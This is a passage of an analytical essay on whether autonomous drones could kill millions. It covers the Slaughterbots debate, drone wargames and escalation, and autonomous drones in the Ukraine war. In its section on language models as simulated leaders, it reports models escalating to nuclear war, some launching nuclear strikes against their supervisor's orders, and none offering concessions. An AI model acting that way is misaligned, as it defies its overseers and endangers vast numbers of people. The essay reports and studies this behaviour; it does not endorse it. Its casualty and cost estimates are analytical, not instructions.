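However, drones attacking civilians might fail more or less often than drones in Ukraine do. Soldiers there have jammers, nets and guns, which civilians would lack. But skilled pilots fly most of the Ukrainian drones, and a drone searching an unfamiliar city by itself would make mistakes that a pilot would not.

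People would also hide, so one death per arriving drone is most plausible in the first minutes of an attack, when the streets are full, and much less plausible once everyone is indoors. Hundreds of civilians spent about two months under the Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol in 2022, so Turchin is too pessimistic in arguing that people cannot survive in their basements for more than a few days. But the civilians at Azovstal had some food and water, and many households would run out within a week or two. Sheltering would therefore save many lives if help arrived or the attacker ran out of drones, but far fewer if the attacks continued.

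Keeping up such attacks takes an army. Ukraine's defence minister said that its forces "eliminated" 88,898 Russian soldiers with drones over the winter, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukraine’s winter drone strikes hit 92,500 Russian soldier*. At that pace, eliminating a million people would take almost three years. That is fast enough to count as a catastrophe, but the deaths would all be in one region, and the minister's count probably includes many soldiers who were wounded rather than killed. Reaching that pace also took a country's whole war effort, along a front where the enemy keeps coming within range.

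The other limit is the number of crews. Brovdi says in NV's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews* that the average Ukrainian strike crew makes about three confirmed hits a month. If each hit killed one person, killing a million people in a year would take nearly 28,000 crews. Brovdi wants each crew to make ten hits a month, which would reduce the number of crews needed to about 8,300.

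Autonomy could remove this limit, and it matters more here than price does. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) argued that the main strategic effect of autonomous weapons would be their scalability, meaning that an attacker can do more damage just by having more of them. With piloted drones, an attacker also has to find and train more pilots, and each could refuse. A government that could launch a million drones with a few hundred loyal technicians would not need to persuade thousands of people to take part in a massacre.

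### Nuclear weapons, bombing and blockade

A state that already has nuclear weapons would gain little from drones as a means of killing millions. Maas and colleagues give an estimate of $4.9 million for an American B61 nuclear bomb. If one bomb killed 200,000 people, it would cost about $25 per death, a sixteenth of Aguirre's estimate for drones. This excludes the aircraft and the enormous cost of developing the bomb, which the United States has already paid. Maas and colleagues also cite the American nuclear war plan of 1962, which would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. If three in four drones failed and each of the rest killed one person, killing that many people would take more than a billion drones.

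The comparison is closer for a state without nuclear weapons, because it could not easily make the material for a bomb. Maas and colleagues judge that drone swarms would be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "but not dramatically so", and that some states might find them easier to obtain. They quote Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, who thinks swarms could do as much damage as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but not as much as most modern nuclear weapons.

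Ordinary weapons can also kill on this scale. American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945. The German siege of Leningrad killed at least 800,000 civilians between 1941 and 1944, mostly by starvation. An army close enough to a city to attack it with hundreds of thousands of short-range drones could usually shell it or cut off its food instead. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a leading critic of autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense that there are "far cheaper ways" than robotic tanks to flatten a city. He was explaining why he worries less about tanks than about small weapons cheap enough to use in vast numbers.

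Drones might cause more deaths by making blockades easier to enforce than by striking people directly. Brovdi told Reuters that his force had cut traffic on a main Russian supply road to Crimea by more than two-thirds in a month. The authorities in Crimea have begun to ration fuel. Ukraine says it does not attack civilians, and a fuel shortage is much less severe than a famine. But an attacker willing to starve civilians could keep food and medicine out of a region with far fewer drones than it would need to kill the inhabitants directly. Hunger would take months to kill on that scale, though, which would give other governments time to break the blockade or negotiate.

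### The argument over "Slaughterbots"

Much of this dispute goes back to *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film released in November 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Russell helped make it. In the film, companies develop tiny autonomous drones for armed forces, and unknown attackers then use them to kill politicians and students.

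Paul Scharre replied in December. In the opening of his article, which his think tank, CNAS (2017), reprinted, he called the film "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed but said that the story relied on four assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018), an online magazine, quotes:

- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
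- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

He considered these "questionable, at best" and in some cases "completely fanciful".

Russell, Aguirre and two colleagues replied to Scharre in 2018. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), a blog post, quotes their reply, which rested on scalability. They argued that because autonomous weapons need no individual supervision, a small number of people could launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of them, making them potential weapons of mass destruction. They disputed Scharre's first assumption by pointing out that the Switchblade was already being mass-produced for use against people. According to Turchin's summary, they also argued that states might have reason to build large drone forces, that defence would be difficult and that terrorists could get hold of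 the weapons.

"Essentially unlimited" is too strong, since somebody has to make the drones, move them and keep them charged. But autonomy removes the need for a pilot for each drone, and Scharre doesn't answer that point in his list.

Events since then have partly supported both sides. Russell's group was right that states would mass-produce small drones to kill people. But those states use them mainly as battlefield weapons, whereas Scharre's first assumption was about weapons of mass destruction. He was also right about defences if three in four drones fail, although these failures protect soldiers much more than they would protect a city. Criminal groups now regularly attack with drones, so governments have not kept the technology to themselves, but no terrorist group has yet carried out a mass attack like the one in the film.

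A critic drew a broader lesson from the lack of such attacks in a comment on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, an essay in which Aguirre set out his case. Three years after the film, the critic wrote, nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, which suggested that they were neither easy to build nor very useful. The first half of this argument is weaker now, because armies have since fielded small drones that may choose their own targets. The second half is still plausible, because armies have had years to develop drones for killing civilians in large numbers and none is known to have done so.

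Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, agreed with Russell's group that the drones were coming and argued that governments should fund research on defences before they needed them. This makes sense even if Scharre was right, since better defences would help his view stay true, and the defences would be urgent if Russell was right.

### Would anyone want to?

Choussat revived the argument in July 2026 with the new claim that a drone for killing indiscriminately is easier to build than one for the battlefield. Unlike a military drone, it does not have to tell enemies from friends, see through camouflage or hit a vehicle where it is weak. Poor target recognition, which limits autonomous weapons in war, would therefore not protect civilians from someone who wanted to kill them all. Choussat also expects many people to die after the first attack because they could not safely go out for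 food or medical care.

On Choussat's account, the United States and China would probably be the first to perfect autonomous drones, but they would have little use for them for mass killing because they already have nuclear weapons. The danger would come from smaller states that copied the designs or received them from an ally, and perhaps later from terrorists. If Choussat is right, a race between great powers could make mass killing easier even if neither attempted it, because the race would fund the research and lower the price of the parts.

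Critics have replied that anyone who wants to kill civilians indiscriminately already has simpler ways to do it, such as bombing a city or destroying its water supply. Choussat answers that drones would let a weak state threaten a large part of a distant city, which it could not do with the same quantity of ordinary explosives. This is probably true if the drones work as well as Choussat expects, but no army has shown that drones can search a city by themselves.

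Another critic suggested that weak states would keep such drones for retaliation, as nuclear states have done with their bombs, and that this might discourage invasions. Choussat replied that if many more governments had nuclear weapons, some would use them. Both points can be right, because even if most owners never used such drones, the chance of someone using them would grow with the number of owners.

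Terrorists would also have to test complex weapons repeatedly, and intelligence services watch for such tests. One critic pointed out that a failed shipment could cost a group millions of dollars and provoke an attack on its bases. These obstacles would shrink if armies stockpiled millions of suitable drones, since a group could then try to steal them or find a sponsor. But the group would still have to succeed many times, on several continents, to kill a million people.

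The motive is easiest to imagine in a government that turns on its own population. Such a government would already control the territory, so it would not need long-range drones or a way past another country's air defences. In Rwanda in 1994, well over a hundred thousand people took part in murdering at least half a million in about a hundred days, mostly with simple weapons. Autonomous drones could allow a small group to kill that many. Maas and colleagues mention genocide and internal repression as cases that need more research. A genocide confined to one country would not count as a global catastrophe, however many people it killed.

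A drone race could also lead to mass killing without anyone planning it from the start. Turchin points out that the Soviet Union built about a hundred times as many nuclear weapons as it would have needed to do unacceptable damage to an undefended United States. If states overbuilt drones in the same way, their stockpiles would be large enough for a catastrophe even though every drone was meant for enemy soldiers. A mistaken order or a change of government could then turn them on civilians. But most of the drones would be in depots, and until somebody moved them, they could reach only a few of their possible victims.

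Drones could plausibly kill hundreds of thousands of people in one region, either in a long war or in a massacre of people who cannot defend themselves. To kill a million across several regions, an attacker would have to overcome every obstacle in several places at once, and the states best able to do that already have weapons that would kill that many people faster.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that tracks their accuracy, give a 75% chance that slaughterbots will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035, according to Founders Pledge. An earlier Metaculus question, on whether an autonomous weapon would assassinate somebody by 2025, resolved "no" in January 2025. Fifty deaths are one twenty-thousandth of a million, so a person could accept the 75% forecast and still expect that drones alone will never cause a global catastrophe.

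## Wargames and simulated crises

Drones alone are unlikely to kill a million people across several regions, but a clash involving drones could grow into a war that does. Much depends on how commanders respond to the first losses. Real crises are a poor guide to this because no two differ only in whether an aircraft had a crew. In a wargame, a researcher can give several teams the same crisis, change only that detail, and compare their decisions.

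### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg (2022) recruited 28 people with military experience for *Wargame of Drones* and divided them at random into seven teams. Half of the participants had worked in air defence or with drones. Each team played American military planners and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis. The invented country of Katunia, which was in a territorial dispute with an American ally, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in the ally's airspace. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

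None of the teams that lost a drone proposed a military strike, but all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred measures such as public condemnation, a higher alert level or fighter escorts for later flights. Two of the teams that lost a crew also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, although they knew this was risky.

Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, calls this "remote-controlled restraint" and gives two reasons for it. Officers who lose a drone rather than a crew see less need to weaken the enemy to prevent another attack, and they are less angry. One player joked about sending Katunia a bill, and another said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." A colonel whose team had lost a crew said that the gloves were off. But anger explains only part of the difference, since all the teams spent most of their time on practical questions, such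 as how to deter another attack.

Seven teams is a small sample, but the result was clear-cut. If three of the teams had been certain to propose strikes whatever they lost, random assignment would have had only a one in 35 chance of giving the crewed aircraft to exactly those three. A bigger problem is that the two versions differed in deaths as well as in the type of aircraft, with four people killed in one and nobody in the other. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 US military officers, telling some that the pilot had died, some that the enemy had captured him and some that he had been rescued. On average, the officers wanted a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot survived.

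This restraint may not last beyond the first few drone losses. Three of the four drone teams worried about looking weak, and one threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones to spare.

Restraint could also encourage attacks. Lin-Greenberg ran another wargame, which showed that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a drone if they expect no retaliation. States also send drones on missions for which they would not risk a crew. Suppose two states flying crewed aircraft would have two shootdowns in a decade, each with a 30% chance of leading to strikes. If using drones lowered that chance to 5%, it would reduce the expected number of strikes only if there were fewer than 12 shootdowns in the decade.

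The experiment also concerned an unarmed drone that the enemy destroyed. If an armed drone kills ten soldiers, their government will probably not be much calmer than if a piloted aircraft had killed them.

### When the weapons respond first

A wargame by RAND, an American research organisation, gives more reason to worry. In the game, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) by Yuna Huh Wong and her colleagues, players commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems. The players signalled how determined they were by changing how much autonomy they gave these systems. The speed of the systems then led to unintended escalation. Wong and her colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding an enemy's signals, especially signals that it wants to calm a crisis.

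The two games support different conclusions largely because of whether people or machines responded first. In Lin-Greenberg's game, the players talked before anything more happened. When a member of one drone team asked whether to escalate to deter Katunia, an army officer objected that they didn't want to start a war. A weapon that returns fire by itself leaves no time for that conversation. Suppose the Predator had flown with armed escorts of this kind, and within a minute they had destroyed the missile launcher and killed five of its crew. Katunia would then have five deaths to avenge, even though the Americans had still lost only a machine.

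A weapon's autonomy setting is also a poor signal, because the enemy cannot see it. If a government announces that its drones will return fire automatically, the enemy may think it is bluffing. An enemy that believes the announcement may back down, but the threat is believable only because the government has given up some of its ability to hold back, so a single stray drone could start the fighting.

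RAND's game suggested that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. This is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's results, since an enemy has less to fear from destroying a drone if nobody will retaliate. Drones could therefore make incidents more common, though each would be less dangerous.

RAND calls its report exploratory, and a single game can show that speed may cause unwanted escalation but not how often it would. Lin-Greenberg's comparison is stronger evidence, but only about drones that people control. Together, the two studies suggest that autonomy is a greater danger in a crisis than the number of drones. Researchers could test this directly by rerunning the Katunia scenario with armed escorts and letting the escorts return fire on their own in half of the games.

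### Language models as leaders

Other researchers have replaced the human players with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Armed forces are starting to use these models to analyse information and suggest options. This is a limited military use of AI, and experiments with such advisers provide little evidence about drones in particular, since a state without drones could get the same bad advice.

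In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) gave language models control of eight simulated nations. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which could choose actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. In a policy brief for HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, they wrote that models might make fewer emotional decisions than people but could be less predictable and more inclined to escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common than escalation. Some models got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

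Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have not behaved much better. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models in other simulations. According to Fujimoto and Benz, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and models with better reasoning were no safer.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three later models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side responsible knew it was accidental.

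| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or beyond | Reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes or beyond | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from only 14 plays per model, counting both sides when a model played against itself, so 7% is a single case.

The program's accidents caused two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war. In both, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme but less destructive action, and the program raised it to the maximum. These accidents are the closest parallel in Payne's games to a drone that attacks by mistake. They led to all-out war because GPT-5.2 was already near the top of the scale. A similar accident early in a crisis might have done much less damage.

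Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from minor ones to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply.

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. It escalated to tactical nuclear use in all of them, compared with 17% of its open-ended games. The deadline was a fixed final turn and did not shorten the time a model had to think, so this result doesn't directly support RAND's worry about speed. It shows what GPT-5.2 did when it was about to lose permanently. Payne also acknowledges that games with and without deadlines had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

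### The model or the rules?

The rules of the game may explain some of this aggression. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), who work at the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, had models play two nuclear powers with a border dispute. They let the players set their own goals and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The two sides carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They also avoided war when League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when that side also had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

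League and Dawson suspect that the objective caused the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training text, which contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson acknowledge that they ran each version too few times to settle the question. They propose a few hundred runs with one model, varying only whether it has an objective and whether it chooses from a menu.

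This result is only partly reassuring, even if it is correct. A real government would usually tell its advisers what it wanted from a dispute, so the version that ended in nuclear use may be the most realistic.

League and Dawson also say that Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of his games. In Payne's overview, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising an alert. Individual models used nuclear weapons at lower rates, although at least one side could still have used one in 95% of games.

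### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models' advice on single decisions instead of running whole games. Specialists in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. Each prompt named a real state as the one seeking advice. In the escalation scenarios, the model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force.

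Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

This is far less nuclear use than in Payne's games, partly because longer games give models more chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28% of games that long. The lowest rate in Payne's games was 64%, so the number of turns cannot explain the whole gap. The rest may come from the conflict building up over many turns, from how players could win Payne's games, or from differences between model versions.

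Jensen and colleagues put each prompt to each model five times, listing the options in a random order, and the models often changed their advice. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked only once would not see this variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency isn't necessarily a sign of caution.

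The advice depended on which state the models were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that this gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or use rose by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models, with no clear effect on the other five.

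A model that is cautious in a crisis may still oppose arms control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models on escalation and never recommended nuclear use, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused most often, about 70% of the time. Some of these refusals occurred because the questions offered only two options, cooperating or not cooperating. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

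Jensen and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so their results cannot show whether the models are more warlike than officers would be. Payne cites an earlier experiment in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Neither the models' choices nor the experts' can be checked against a real nuclear war.

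### A minister decides on limits to autonomous weapons

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 scenarios in which two sides must each choose without knowing what the other will do. In one, a defence minister is negotiating with a rival over drones that can find and kill people without human confirmation, and must decide whether to accept verifiable limits or speed up deployment. Asked for advice, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended speeding up deployment, while Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits.

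The scenario is a prisoner's dilemma, so Grok's advice follows from the minister's interests as the scenario defines them. If the actual situation is a trust dilemma, in which the two sides lack only trust, the scenario makes restraint look less attractive than it is.

This scenario is one of 490 prisoner's dilemmas on many subjects, and Cobben and colleagues do not report separate rates for autonomous weapons. They had each model play both sides. With Claude Opus 4.5, both sides cooperated in 98% of the 490 scenarios, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The average for 15 models was 47%. The models read the same stories, so the differences must come from the models and not only from the rules of the game.

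The models' choices also depended on how the problem was presented. Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemmas and to games of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and disaster follows if neither does. The share of outcomes that were best for both sides together fell by about 11 percentage points on average, and by 15 to 30 points for some models, including the GPT-5 family. When they removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models made the selfish choice about 91% of the time. An official who summarised the minister's problem as a table of payoffs could therefore get different advice than if they had described it in words.

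On average, the models reached the cooperative outcome in only 57% of the trust dilemmas, which should be easier than the prisoner's dilemmas. GPT-5.2 did so in 31%, below its own rate in the prisoner's dilemmas. A model's willingness to accept limits in one kind of race is therefore poor evidence of what it would advise in another.

A cooperative adviser can also hurt a country whose rival has a less cooperative one. If one minister followed Claude Opus 4.5 and the other followed Grok 4.1 Fast, the first would usually accept limits and the second would usually accelerate. The first minister's country would then suffer what the scenario describes as its worst outcome. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, results were 6 percentage points worse on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

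Cobben and colleagues tried five kinds of intervention on six models, and the most effective was a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side. Across all the scenarios, this raised the share of outcomes that were best for both sides together from 62% to about 93%. Messages and binding contracts helped less and could backfire. In games of chicken, models that predicted the other side would give way often did not give way themselves. The share of these games that ended in disaster rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts.

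In all these experiments with language models, the model's answer counted as the decision. A real minister could reject the advice or ask for more options, and might have wanted to accelerate before consulting anyone. Jensen and colleagues recommend that researchers next study how people and models make such decisions together.

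## What drones have done in recent wars

Real wars provide messier evidence than wargames, but people die in them and leaders may have to answer to voters or generals. Since 2022, armies have used millions of drones in Ukraine, and states have also sent drones against each other in South Asia, over NATO's eastern members and in the Gulf. At least one side had nuclear weapons in each of these confrontations.

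### Drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine

Drones caused less than 10% of the losses in Ukraine in 2022 and about 80% in 2025, according to estimates from the French Institute of International Relations cited in The Public's *Reuters analytics*. Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, puts the share at 70–80% of the killed and wounded on both sides, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). Figures for Russian losses alone are higher, at up to 90% in The Week's *A killer robot revolution* and 96% for one month, March, in Euromaidan Press' *96% of Russia’s record March casualties were caused by drones* (2026).

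*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, that drones account for over 95% of battlefield strikes. The share of strikes is a different measure from the share of casualties, because blowing up an empty truck counts as a strike but causes no casualties.

A share of around 80% is plausible, but nobody outside the two armies can check it. Drone crews film their hits, and Ukraine rewards its crews for each one, while artillery crews often can't see whom they have hit, so the share may be too high. It also doesn't show how many deaths drones have added. Ukraine turned to small drones partly because it was short of shells. If a drone kills a soldier whom a shell would otherwise have killed, the drones' share rises without any increase in total deaths.

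The effect of drones on how the armies fight is easier to see. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a Ukrainian tank commander says the pitched tank battles he remembers from earlier in the war are now all but impossible. Troops once massed along a front line, but The Week now describes a "kill zone" 20 miles wide, in which small groups of soldiers shelter in foxholes.

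Drones also killed at least 1,376 civilians in 2025 and wounded at least 10,089, more than all other weapons combined and almost three times the 2024 level. UNN's *2025 became the deadliest year for Ukrainians* takes these figures from the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of independent researchers. Around Kherson, Russian crews hunt civilians with FPV drones, a practice known as "human safari". The pilots watch their victims on a screen, so human control protects civilians only if the pilot wants to spare them.

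### Jamming, cable and onboard guidance

Most small attack drones still fail. Choussat estimates that only one in four arrives, while Bondar found success rates of 10–20% for ordinary FPV drones and 70–80% for those with last-mile guidance. If ordinary drones succeed 15% of the time and guided ones 75%, an overall rate of 25% would require one drone in six to have guidance. Far fewer of Ukraine's drones had guidance in 2024, so the estimates probably describe different periods or kinds of drone. The 70–80% figure comes from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, and some of those manufacturers sell the guidance.

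Jamming causes much of this failure, and each workaround has led to another. Russia developed drones that trail a fibre-optic cable several miles long. The cable carries the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. But the cable's weight reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry and shortens its flight, according to Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

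Onboard guidance avoids the weight. Bondar describes its use on the Molniya, a Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood that originally cost about $300. As with Ukraine's last-mile software, the operator picks the target. The onboard computer then tracks it as a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying it as a tank or a bus.

VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a Ukrainian attack that shows the difference onboard guidance can make. Near the village of Borysivka, two pilots tried to hit warehouses where a Russian drone crew was thought to be hiding, but jamming brought down both drones. A third pilot flew a Bumblebee, which has onboard guidance, selected one wall as the target and switched control to the software. The Bumblebee still hit the wall after losing its link close to the ground.

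The Ukrainian Hornet drone can lose its link to its operator even without enemy jamming. It communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and in a steep dive its antenna can lose line of sight to the satellite, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. The drone's software can then finish the attack, as it can when the link is jammed.

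The latest step is to remove the control link. Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian specialist who inspected the V2Us, reported that a Molniya with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer, had hit a Ukrainian facility. According to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, he warned that drone detectors would no longer save people, since such a drone needs no radio signal for a detector to pick up. Jamming is a good defence against piloted drones, but it also gives the enemy a strong reason to build drones that need no pilot. Two armies could therefore end up with autonomous weapons that neither had originally intended to build.

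### How much of this is autonomous?

The Decoder reports that Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI in 2024, equal to about one in 200 of the roughly two million produced that year. The share has probably grown since, because guidance modules are now in mass production and every mass-produced Russian Molniya has basic guidance by default. But Bondar gives only about 2,200 launches of the main attack version, the Molniya-2, for September 2025. That is less than half a percent of Russia's monthly drone production, since The Week puts the yearly total at more than six million, or about 500,000 a month. In nearly all the drones with AI, the software only follows a target that a person has picked.

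Even operations without soldiers on the battlefield may depend on human operators. In April 2026, Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Decoder notes that people steered the ground robots by remote control in a comparable operation in December 2024.

The V2U is still the best candidate for an autonomous weapon in regular use. Those that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-phone modems, so a pilot could have flown them. Those from October and November had no modem or other communications link, according to Bondar, so nobody could have steered them after launch. She concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

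However, Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna could be flying a preset route to a fixed point. The later V2Us also don't show whether the seven V2Us that attacked vehicles and people at a market in Velykyi Burluk in May 2025 chose their own targets. Bondar treats that attack as autonomous target selection, but V2Us still had modems a month or two afterwards.

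The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is better. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station there, hit a neighbouring building and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software chose the exact target on the final stretch. Ukrainian specialists found code on a recovered computer module showing which objects the software could recognise, including propane tanks. Bondar considers this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, provided the findings hold up.

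People still chose the petrol station as the target, so the software's role was smaller than "killer robot" suggests. The three died because the software failed to steer the drone around a building. If it had worked properly and the drone had hit the propane, more people might have died.

Ukraine may have gone further two years earlier. Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claims that ten drones cut their own communication links near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without human involvement in the decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Kyiv has not confirmed this and probably won't. Such drones may leave no video or operator's log, so claims like this would be hard to prove or disprove.

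Others doubt that such weapons exist at all. More than a dozen people told Euromaidan Press that no drone yet finds, selects and strikes targets by itself. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, the Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that drones with AI still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, but the V2Us without modems appeared after that. Most likely, a few hundred or a few thousand of the millions of drones in this war have so far chosen their own targets, mostly within an area that a person had picked.

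### Why people still choose most targets

The software is poor at telling soldiers from civilians. Armoured vehicles and howitzers look distinctive, so it can be trained to recognise them. But both armies also drive to the front in civilian cars and vans, as Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out, and a drone could hardly identify these as military without seeing uniformed soldiers get in. A human pilot who has watched the same road all morning may know which vans belong to the army.

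A drone's mistakes can also kill troops on its own side. An expert told UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication* that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself might go wrong on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians. He expects operators to keep guiding drones to the target area, even if software then searches it. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reported similar caution among Ukrainian developers.

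Letting software choose the target would also bring a smaller gain than last-mile guidance did. That guidance already lets most drones hit a target that a pilot has chosen, so the success rate would rise little. The main benefit would be that an army needs fewer pilots. That matters a great deal to Ukraine, which is short of soldiers, and it would matter to any army that could fly more drones if it had more crews.

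The incentive is therefore growing even though the software is still bad at choosing targets. Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). McAuliffe thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating on one battlefield within a few years (2026, *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*). The technology is also moving into larger weapons. Ukrainian intelligence reports Russian cruise missiles that can search for and choose their own targets (Molfar Intelligence Institute, *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*), and a mistake by one of these would kill far more people than a mistake by a V2U drone.

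### Ukraine's attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine, with drones that it had smuggled close to the bases in trucks. Most of the targets were long-range bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials thought that about 20 were hit and around ten of those destroyed. UNIAN reports that Ukraine also claimed that drones which lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads armed automatically on detecting a target.

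Russia's published nuclear policy allows it to use nuclear weapons after an attack on critical military sites if the attack would disrupt its nuclear response. Russia did not use them after the Ukrainian attack. Five days later, it launched more than 400 drones and dozens of missiles at Kyiv and other cities, and called this a response. But it had launched over 470 drones the night before the Ukrainian attack, so it might have carried out a similar raid anyway.

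The drones widened the war geographically, since Ukraine had no other way of hitting a base in Siberia. Without them, Ukraine would probably have left the more distant bases alone rather than done something worse. The drones did not bring any new country or type of weapon into the war. They may also have saved lives, because Russia had been using the bombers they hit to fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities.

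Russia may have shown restraint partly because the attack did not threaten its ability to retaliate. Most of its nuclear warheads are for missiles on land and in submarines, which were unaffected by the loss of ten or twenty bombers. An attack that disarmed Russia or left it unable to detect incoming nuclear missiles would be more dangerous. Ukrainian drones had come closer to that in May 2024, when they damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons then either.

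### Four days between India and Pakistan

In May 2025 India and Pakistan became the first nuclear-armed states to send large numbers of drones against each other. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, and India blamed Pakistan. On 7 May India used missiles and bombs from crewed aircraft to attack what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir. Pakistan shot down several of the aircraft.

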